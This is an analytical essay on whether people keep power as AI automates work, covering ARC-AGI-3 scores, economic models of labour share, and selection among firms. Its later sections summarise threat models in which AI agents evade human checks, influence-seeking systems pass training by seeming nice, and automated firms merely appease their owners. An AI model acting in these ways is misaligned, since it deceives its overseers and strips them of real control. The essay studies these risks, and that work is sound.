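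New general-purpose models arrive quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models tested by the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026. Those entries are 55, 27 and 49 days apart, and the entries for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are 84 and 69 days apart. These intervals are only a rough guide to *T*, because a new general model may not have been trained on anything about the insurer's batteries, and adding a paragraph of instructions may not require a new model.

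### When a response cannot wait

A situation calls for improvisation only if a response is due sooner than the retraining time, *T*. A response is due when further delay, or another wrong response, would do damage that the institution can neither absorb nor repair.

An insurer that overpays on battery claims can correct its rules and raise its premiums next year, so its response is due long after *T*. An electricity grid operator who sees an unknown fault spreading may have minutes to respond. Many situations fall between these two, and in those it matters whether the response requires retraining or only new instructions. A tax office with four weeks to respond to a new avoidance scheme has too little time to train a model but plenty to rewrite the model's instructions.

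A deadline shorter than *T* doesn't prove that anyone must improvise. The grid operator may be able to disconnect the affected region, a standard response that works against many faults nobody has seen before. When improvisation is necessary, the test doesn't determine whether a person or an AI system has to do it, because that depends on who is available and how well AI systems now handle unfamiliar cases.

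### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a system

The best-known measure of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing it, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

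The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also checked the games against one another. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for such games, later levels carry more weight and the penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions earns about a quarter of the credit for that level. Anyone can practise on 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 others for its own evaluations and another 55 for its competition.

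### Scores from March to November 2026

People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. By September, scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's provider to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

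| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best system tested | March | Below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a second-hand account of results that the foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's own list mixes the two harnesses, which makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. On the same harness,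 the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still a very large increase for two months.

The difference between the harnesses seems to come largely from memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Some of the model's apparent inability to deal with unfamiliar games therefore came from losing what it had just worked out. An institution would normally use the provider's memory features, so the higher scores better indicate what it could deploy.

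Even a perfect score leaves much of what makes exceptions hard untested. The games are turn-based, so nothing happens while the model thinks, and the score counts actions rather than minutes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system can respond before a deadline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". In September, however, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

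Because of cost, an institution with an unfamiliar case might still prefer to ask a person first and automate the answer later. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game if it covered each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Ordinary office work

Tests of office work are closer to what institutions delegate, though most of their tasks are of familiar kinds. AA-AnalystAgent, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions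 correctly on all five independent attempts and got each of the others wrong at least once.

By November the same model, using its provider's memory features, had a perfect score on the games it had never seen. If weakness at novelty were the main obstacle to delegation, one would expect the model to have done well on such questions long before then. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and requiring a correct answer five times out of five is strict. Still, an analyst who sometimes gives a different answer to the same question causes problems that have little to do with improvisation.

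Progress on the two kinds of test has also been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model closed about a fifth of the gap between the older model's score and a perfect score, compared with about three fifths on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. The office figures are all OpenAI's own, and neither kind of test covers the case that matters most here, an unfamiliar problem in the middle of ordinary office work.

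### General adaptability or targeted preparation?

ARC-AGI-3 scores may have risen because AI systems have become better at handling new situations in general, or because developers have prepared them well for this kind of game.

The ARC Prize Foundation has described how such preparation works. A developer has a model generate and solve more tasks of the same type, keeps the solutions that pass a reliable check, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of tasks, the model has seen so many similar problems that a new one requires little adaptation. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this happened with its two earlier sets of puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used the puzzles' numerical code for colours in its reasoning even though nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC.

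Results on the second set, ARC-AGI-2, also suggest that specialised preparation can greatly improve scores. The winning competition score rose from about 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Faisal reports that a puzzle-solving model trained from scratch reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, too few for a general assistant.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from researchers that GPT-6 Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The Standard harness weakens this objection because it gives every provider the same minimal interface. When OpenAI published its own results in July, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His distinction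 covers preparation in the software around the model, but not preparation in its training.

There is some evidence of real adaptation. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and plans in the games. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But a player who had practised on thousands of similar games would also be efficient. The score counts only actions within a game, not earlier practice, so efficiency alone cannot show whether the model adapted or relied on that practice.

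The distinction between adaptability and preparation is crucial if "requires improvisation" means that an AI system has to work out new responses as events unfold, but the retraining cycle benefits either way. If the systems have become more adaptable, they can supply some of the first answers themselves, and fewer exceptions reach people. If the gains came from preparation, retraining took about six months. Systems could barely begin this type of task in March, and the best one had nearly mastered it by September, even though the tasks' designers had tried to make preparation difficult.

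Most institutions would struggle to match that speed, because the games are unusually well suited to retraining. A computer can easily generate new games and immediately check whether a player has won, whereas nobody can immediately check whether a disability decision was right.

### Where the cycle breaks down

In early 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation named two conditions for automating a type of work with reasoning models. The model must contain enough knowledge of the subject, and there must be an exact way to measure whether an answer is correct. Meeting these conditions is expensive, so the foundation expected companies to start where the investment would pay off. The expense is justified for common battery claims but may never be for benefit claims from people with very rare diseases.

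Rare events also provide few examples for retraining. If many organisations use the same developer, it can pool their cases. A type of claim that each insurer sees once in ten years will turn up about 50 times a year among 500 insurers. Pooling doesn't help a country that needs examples of its own constitutional crises. Developers can generate practice cases instead, but somebody has to imagine the event first, and the check on each answer is only as good as the simulation.

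People must still supply many of the first answers to unfamiliar cases, but handing over routine claims tends to erode the skill the adjuster needs to do this. When she misjudged a battery claim in the past, one customer lost money, but now the next version of the system will repeat her mistaken rule in every claim it fits. If an AI system gives the first answer and nobody checks it before it enters the training data, any mistake in it will be repeated in the same way.

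Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch its next test in early 2027. The test is meant to measure whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. Good results would make it more plausible that AI could answer questions that no expert has answered.

Finally, some situations never recur, so a better next version of the AI doesn't help with them. A country that replaces its currency has no earlier attempt of its own to train on, but it chooses the date and can rehearse for years. In the first days of an invasion, a country can't stop to practice or delay its response.

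## Whether people keep power by keeping the unfamiliar work

As long as AI systems cannot handle unfamiliar situations that need a quick response, people have to handle them. This suggests an economic objection to gradual disempowerment. Workers whom nobody can replace are usually well paid and hard to ignore. If AI did all the routine work but people still had to handle anything new, they would do much less than today but might keep most of the income and a good deal of leverage.

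### The premise of near-total replacement

Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will outcompete people in almost all societal functions, which rules out people keeping power by keeping the unfamiliar work. Their reason is that AI differs from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic while people moved on to more complex work. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum is needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the more complex work as well, leaving people none to move to. Households would then lose their main source of income, and with it most of the influence their spending has over what the economy produces. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States.

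If AI could tell which calculation was needed in familiar situations but not in new ones, people would keep a role, and the premise that AI replaces them in almost all tasks would be too strong. "Almost all" does allow people to keep a few per cent of the tasks. That could still be a basis for power, because in some economic models a few per cent of the tasks can earn most of the income.

### What 5 per cent of the tasks can earn

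Economists who study automation often treat output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this framework in 2019 to study how AI might affect growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a version in which people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

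Suppose people keep a fraction *b* of the tasks. Let *L* be the amount of human labour and *K* the amount of machine labour, in the same units, so that *K* = 100*L* means machines can do a hundred times as much work as all people together. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another. If a task becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to the rest, its use relative to them falls by about *s* per cent. Korinek and Suh's simulations set *s* at 0.5. Leaving out a constant for general productivity, output is then

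*Y* = 1 / (*b*²/*L* + (1 − *b*)²/*K*).

In a competitive market, a unit of labour earns what one more unit would add to output. For human labour, this is *Y*² × *b*²/*L*². Multiplying by *L* gives people's total income, and dividing by *Y* gives their share of all income, *Y* × *b*²/*L*. Substituting the formula for *Y* gives

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *b*)/*b*)² × *L*/*K*).

When people keep 5 per cent of the tasks, (1 − *b*)/*b* is 19 and its square is 361.

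| Machine labour | People's share if they can do only the kept tasks | People's share if they can do any task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *K* = *L* | 0.3% | 50% |
| *K* = 19*L* | 5% | 5% |
| *K* = 100*L* | 22% | 22% |
| *K* = 361*L* | 50% | 50% |
| *K* = 1,000*L* | 73% | 73% |

The columns differ only when machine labour is fairly scarce. If employers hire people only for the kept tasks, then at *K* = *L* the whole workforce does a twentieth of the tasks, and one more worker adds very little output. Korinek and Suh let people do routine work too, for the same pay as machines, so people's share is *L*/(*K* + *L*). Once machine labour exceeds 19 times human labour, people earn more by specialising in the kept tasks, and the formula applies.

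From that point on, people gain from every further increase in machine labour. If aircraft and fuel were almost free but every flight still needed a pilot, airlines would bid up pilots' pay until it made up most of the ticket price. Routine work likewise becomes so cheap that the tasks people keep are what limits output. At *K* = 1,000*L*, an hour of human work costs as much as about 2,800 hours of machine work.

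The result reverses if the economy can easily do without the kept tasks. For any *s* other than 1, the formula is

share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *b*)/*b*)^(1/*s*) × (*L*/*K*)^((1 − *s*)/*s*)).

With *s* = 2 and *K* = 1,000*L*, people's share is about 0.7 per cent instead of 73 per cent. If travellers readily switched to driverless trains, cheap trains would take most of the pilots' business. Pilots might still earn more because the whole economy would be richer, but their share of income would be tiny.

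These figures assume that markets are competitive, *s* is the same for all tasks, land and minerals are not scarce, and all workers can do the kept tasks equally well. They also hold *b* at 5 per cent while machine labour grows a thousandfold. The objection depends most on *s* staying low, *b* not shrinking too fast, and most people being able to do unfamiliar work.

### Whether the economy can do without unfamiliar work

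Korinek and Suh describe their value of 0.5 as standard in the literature, but it isn't an estimate for unfamiliar work. In an emergency, the right value may be close to zero. For example, when an unknown fault is spreading through an electricity grid, no amount of routine work makes up for the lack of an engineer.

An institution has more options over several years than in a crisis. The insurer with the roof batteries could refuse to cover any product that has been on sale for less than five years, or pay every unusual claim below a certain amount without reviewing it. Manufacturers could standardise batteries so that fewer unusual claims arise. None of these measures requires an AI system to handle a new kind of case, and each reduces the need for an adjuster who can. They also become more attractive as her pay rises. If an hour of her time costs as much as 2,800 machine hours, the insurer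 can afford a very wasteful alternative. People who do unfamiliar work therefore probably have more leverage in a crisis than over a decade.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes a related distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if that work also grows or becomes ever more valuable. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work stay limited. Restrepo's tentative examples of bottlenecks include energy production, logistics, decision making and national security. Supplementary work might include hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges.

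Unfamiliar cases arise both in work that growth depends on, such as energy and defence, and in work it doesn't depend on, such as hotels and courts. If only people can handle the unfamiliar cases in energy or defence, the shortage of their labour limits growth and their pay rises. If the remaining unfamiliar cases are mostly in hotels and courts, people may keep that work forever while their share of income approaches zero.

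Restrepo's forecast doesn't settle which of these is more likely, because he assumes that AI can eventually do all work given enough computing power. On that assumption, the economy automates every bottleneck, wages can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. But Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed", because output would barely depend on human work.

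In his account of the transition, when automation is limited by knowledge of how to do a task rather than by a shortage of computing, workers earn a scarcity premium for bottleneck tasks that machines cannot yet do. They lose it abruptly when the last of those tasks is automated. High pay for people who handle unfamiliar work would therefore be weak evidence that they will keep their position, since they would earn the same premium the year before losing it.

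### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ in whether machines can ever do that last task. Machines eventually can if human tasks have a maximum complexity, but some tasks always remain for people if complexity has no upper limit.

In the "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity is unbounded and the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep pace. In two other scenarios, complexity is bounded, and machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other. Wages collapse before that point in both, after about three years in the faster one. In the fourth, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough machines have accumulated to make human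 labour scarce again.

Kulveit and colleagues based their illustration of the future labour market on a bounded case from these simulations. In it, the fraction of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time, and wages rise for a while before collapsing. If AI never learned to deal with the unfamiliar, the fourth scenario would be a better guide. That scenario supports the objection on wages. But nine years is long enough for governments to rewrite tax systems and voting rules, and people who had lost their bargaining power in the meantime might not regain the influence that used to go with their wages.

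An endless supply of human tasks is also not enough by itself, because the supply can shrink faster than machines accumulate. With the parameter values in the simulations, the outcome depends on how fast the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks:

- Below 9 per cent a year, wages grow as fast as output in the long run and people keep a steady share of income.
- Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow more slowly than output. At 12 per cent, for instance, wages grow by 12 per cent a year and output by 18, so people become rapidly richer while their share approaches zero. (The paper states that labour's share approaches one in this range, but its own growth rates imply the opposite.)
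- Above 18 per cent, wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work and stay there.

A decline of 9 per cent a year halves the remaining tasks in about eight years. Whether unfamiliar work shrinks that fast depends on how quickly retraining turns exceptions into routine and how quickly new kinds of cases appear. Under the formula for people's share, if *b* falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, machine labour has to more than quadruple to keep that share where it was.

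Scarce natural resources make it harder for wages to keep rising as work is automated. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, human labour is no longer scarcer than machine labour, even though only people can still do some tasks.

Korinek and Suh's model applies only indirectly to improvisation, because it measures complexity by the computing power a task needs, and an unfamiliar task may not need much. They also hold that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering was a new job, but it consists of things people had long done, such as deciding what they want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. On this view a new job can contain hardly any unfamiliar work, so *b* may be smaller than the number of new occupations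 suggests. However, somebody has to find the new combination, and that is close to improvisation.

People could also keep tasks by law or custom. Korinek and Suh discuss jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which a society may reserve for people even though machines could do them. In one simulation, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts to hold back automation in the fourteenth year. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Here people's position depends on someone continuing to enforce a rule, whether or not AI is weak at novelty.

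### Which people keep the work

The calculation so far assumes that everyone can do the tasks kept for people. Suppose instead that *K* = 100*L* and that only one person in ten can handle unfamiliar work, while the other nine compete with machines for routine work. By the same formula, with *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 5 per cent, the first group receives about 74 per cent of all income and the second group shares about 0.2 per cent.

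Korinek and Suh reach a similar conclusion when they let workers differ in skill. If machines never reach the most complex tasks, an ever smaller fraction of workers may earn ever higher wages, while the rest earn no more than the machines that replace them. People can lose skill when they hand over routine cases, which makes it more likely that the group with high wages will be small. This might not count as gradual disempowerment, because some people would still be powerful, but the difference would be slight for most people.

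### Whether income brings influence

A large income share helps people influence how society runs but doesn't guarantee them a say. People who spend most of the money largely determine what firms produce, and workers whom nobody can replace can threaten to stop working. If people's share were 73 per cent and widely spread, the state would still depend on their taxes, and much of the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear would survive.

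How much power people keep depends on which unfamiliar decisions they make as well as how many, because handling unfamiliar cases is different from deciding what happens in general. An engineer who restarts a power station after a strange fault may be very well paid, but she doesn't choose where the electricity goes. A judge's work may be supplementary in Restrepo's sense, meaning that the economy could grow indefinitely without more of it, but a judge can stop a government from acting.

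### Owning the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, raises an objection that applies even if AI can do everything. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that when wages vanish, income will still go to the owners of the machines, who by default will be people. Superhuman AI can invest for them, so they need no special skill to keep up.

Davidson also considers AI systems that earn their own wages. Because people can build more computing capacity quickly, competition among AI systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving little to save. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax the AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. He sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, since a person can compete just as well by letting AI make money on their behalf without any oversight. He accepts that a small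 fraction of people might own most of the capital. He therefore expects a severe concentration of power among people, and finds it hard to see how everyone could lose power unless AI systems are misaligned, that is, pursue something other than what their owners want.

An owner who doesn't oversee what is done in her name may have only nominal control. A reply to Davidson, apparently by Jan Kulveit, compares such owners to the British monarch. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in what these offices collected and could spend the proceeds, but today the king has practically no say. Likewise, AI managers could run a portfolio of companies in someone's name, pay her a generous allowance and reinvest the rest in projects she doesn't understand. She could give orders, but wouldn't know which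 ones to give or whether the managers had carried them out.

Another commenter objects that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered him. If so, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible concessions than gradual disempowerment.

The essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses a better parallel, the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence. According to the essay, growth came from new kinds of capital, and much of it went to firms that started small and financed themselves from their own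 profits. An investor who owned a share of every established company, as index funds do today, would have missed those firms. An investor who reaches new firms through a pension fund and a venture fund is separated from them by a long chain of intermediaries and has no control over them.

Some readers of the essay point out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This counts against the claim that the aristocracy lost its wealth, but it fits the idea that people can keep a good income long after losing control. Another reader objects, more damagingly, that the industrialists and workers of the time wanted to enrich themselves, not the aristocrats. If a large share of them had been fully devoted to making aristocrats richer, the aristocrats might well have kept their position. AI managers that reliably serve their owners would be devoted in this way.

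This is also Davidson's main answer to the worry about nominal control. He thinks that owners with truthful AI advisers could learn what they need to know, and that AI would have to be fairly egregiously misaligned to fail at investing on people's behalf. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI managers are loyal and honest, and whether an owner could tell. The reply attributed to Kulveit adds that AI systems working for a company or a state may be loyal to the institution instead of the people nominally in charge of it. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses her savings today can live on her wages, but an owner without wages depends completely on governments continuing to respect her property.

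If AI managers were bad at unfamiliar problems, owners would have another source of control, because the managers would have to ask someone what to do when something new came up. But as in the benefits office, this works only if the managers recognise that a case is new, and an owner may have to rely on their summary of it. She could keep real control by insisting on understanding every major decision before it takes effect, but decisions would be slower and returns perhaps lower. Whether she could keep doing this would depend on how strong the competition was.

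## How competition can adapt institutions without anyone inventing a response

An owner who insists on understanding every major decision may lose business to owners who don't. If this happens often enough, the industry ends up with less human oversight even though no owner has changed her mind about it. A population of firms can adapt to new conditions in the same way, without any firm changing how it operates and without any human or AI in those firms working out the response.

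### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked what economists could still predict if managers couldn't tell which decision would bring the most profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road. If the stations move to another road, cars stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

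His business example resembles automation. Wages rise, and every manager says in a survey that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour relative to machinery now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average firm comes to use less labour. Similarly, if AI became cheaper, firms that happened to rely on it heavily would grow, and the industry would automate further without any manager deciding to.

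A firm also needs only to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, which someone wins even if all the runners loaf. An AI system that handles new cases badly can spread if its competitors handle them worse, or if it saves enough money on ordinary cases to cover the cost of its mistakes.

Survivors of competition tend to look wiser than they were, because some survive by luck alone. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, an automated firm's survival through several crises is weak evidence that anyone in it can deal with crises, unless one knows how many similar firms failed.

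### What firms copy

The economist Sidney Winter objected that selection achieves little unless successful behaviour lasts and other firms can copy it. A firm that succeeded through a lucky guess, for example, has nothing to pass on. Richard Nelson and Winter addressed this problem in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) by describing an organisation as a bundle of routines, meaning regular ways of doing things such as setting prices, hiring staff or even looking for better methods. Routines outlast the people who carry them out, much as genes outlast organisms. A profitable firm spreads its routines as it expands, and rivals try to copy them.

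In Nelson and Winter's models, a firm with satisfactory profits keeps its routines. A firm with poor profits searches for alternatives, either methods similar to its own or those its rivals use, and adopts one if it would be more profitable at current prices. Its managers are trying to improve things, but they don't need to understand where the industry is heading.

AI makes routines easier to copy. A good claims department depends partly on habits its staff can't describe, so a rival that obtains the manual gets only part of the routine. If an AI system runs the department, the firm can copy most of the routine by copying the system. Good routines then spread faster, but with less accidental variation. Alchian thought some innovation comes from firms that imitate a rival imperfectly and happen to end up with something better, which can't happen when the copy is exact.

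### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose heavily automated firms hold 5 per cent of a market. Because their costs are lower, their size relative to their rivals grows by a fraction *g* each year. At the start they sell one unit for every 19 that the rest sell, so they reach half the market after *t* years, where

(1 + *g*)^*t* = 19, or *t* = ln 19 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Yearly growth relative to rivals | Years to reach half the market | Years to reach 95% |
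| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 296 | 592 |
| 10% | 31 | 62 |
| 50% | 7 | 15 |

Nobody in this example improvises. Neither the automated firms nor their rivals change what they do between the first year and the last. The people running the rival firms may not even feel that they are losing. If their firms grow by 2 per cent a year while the automated firms grow by about 12, then after 31 years their firms are 85 per cent larger, even though they have lost half the market. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar situation "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth or become richer while their share of economic influence declines.

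Businesses routinely copy their rivals' methods, which speeds this up. If *g* is 10 per cent and firms with 5 per cent of the remaining market also switch to the automated methods each year, automated firms reach half the market in the ninth year instead of the thirty-first.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The example assumes less, because the AI systems never have to improve, but they must stay ahead for decades while other things change. If the advantage reverses for five years, the halfway point comes ten years later.

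Automated firms can also gain a large market share without people losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and rules. In the example, people lose influence only if the change that makes automated firms cheaper also takes decisions away from people. If the savings come from AI doing the typing, the firms can win the whole market and still do what their owners want.

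### What selection needs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions mentions biology, and neither does the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes. If copies are exact, it reads

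change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which its bearer grows, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they go together. In the market example, *z* is 1 for automated firms and 0 for the rest. With *g* at 10 per cent, the automated share rises by 0.5 percentage points in the first year and by 2.4 points a year around the halfway mark. If all firms are alike, the covariance is zero and selection does nothing, however badly they are all doing.

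The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one already has a workable response. Suppose one firm in a hundred happens to have a rule that suits a new condition. The chance that at least one firm has it is 99 per cent among 500 independent firms, 26 per cent among 30, and 3 per cent among 3. But firms that rent the same AI systems aren't independent. If 500 firms use three models with the same settings, they may produce little more variety than three firms would.

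Selection also needs feedback, meaning that a firm must gain or lose by its response. Alchian adds a stricter requirement for a single firm to find the best method by trial and error, that each step must be an improvement. He compares the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound because it would first have to go down.

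In a changing environment, a firm also can't tell whether its results improved because of what it did or because conditions changed. In Alchian's words, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." But because many firms try different things at the same time, the economy as a whole can still contain a response that works, even if each firm's preparation is inadequate. This partly answers Chollet's point that nobody can prepare a system for a world that keeps changing.

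Finally, selection takes time, because a firm with reserves can follow a bad rule for years before it shrinks. If a fault brings down an electricity grid in ten minutes, competition between grid operators over the next decade comes too late to help. And if an event never recurs, those who happened to respond well gain nothing further from their response. Both problems also limit the retraining cycle, although a developer can retrain a system without waiting for any firm to fail.

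States are a special case because there are few of them and they rarely collapse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) nevertheless describes how militaries could lose control through small, sensible decisions, giving AI power because a force without it would be outmatched. Most of this pressure comes from fear of defeat rather than actual war. A government sees a rival automate its air defences and does the same, as governments did with battleships and radar. Copying a rival this way takes foresight but little invention. Automation can therefore spread through armies before a war has shown whether the automated defences work.

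### Which AI systems would spread

Hendrycks argues that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that increase their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A parasitic fluke does this without a plan when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and the fluke inside it.

In his story, companies give AI agents goals and constraints. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things, so it usually earns more. In the ordinary course of business, other companies copy it, and companies cut back human checks to save money as months go by without an agent needing correction.

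Hendrycks adds that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI generations could last minutes. But selection can't run faster than its feedback. If it takes a year to find out whether a system's decisions about benefits were right, selection for right decisions can happen only once a year, even if the developer can copy the system every minute. Selection for decisions that look right to a busy official can run much faster. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread.

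Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from the three conditions alone, because people do some of the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years, mostly successfully. Customers can refuse agents that cheat them, and courts can fine companies so heavily that loose constraints on agents stop being profitable. Such selection works for traits that people can observe and are willing to punish. He says that unprecedented global and economic coordination could stop the competitive process, but ordinary liability law would weaken it in places.

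Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how training could select for a trait that is hard to observe. Training tries out an enormous number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Some policies may seek influence, whatever they would eventually use it for. These would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so the score can't distinguish them from policies that simply do the task. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system.

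Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Influence-seeking could be common because influence is useful for very many goals, and the goal the developer intended is only one. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system may learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

Unlike the fluke, the systems in Part II understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to specific goals. They could probably improvise, so Part II poorly supports the claim that disempowerment can happen without improvisation. But simpler things can also expand their influence. Christiano's examples of influence-seeking patterns include organisms and companies obsessed with growth. A chain that follows one rule, opening a new branch wherever the last one made money, can come to dominate a country's high streets.

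### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario in which competitive pressure transforms a whole economy. Software firms sell assistants that recommend business decisions, and managers discover that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and robotics, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually, the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

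Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, and every version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. Regulators in this version demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

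He calls such a process robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who takes which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up with the others. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, whoever is responsible.

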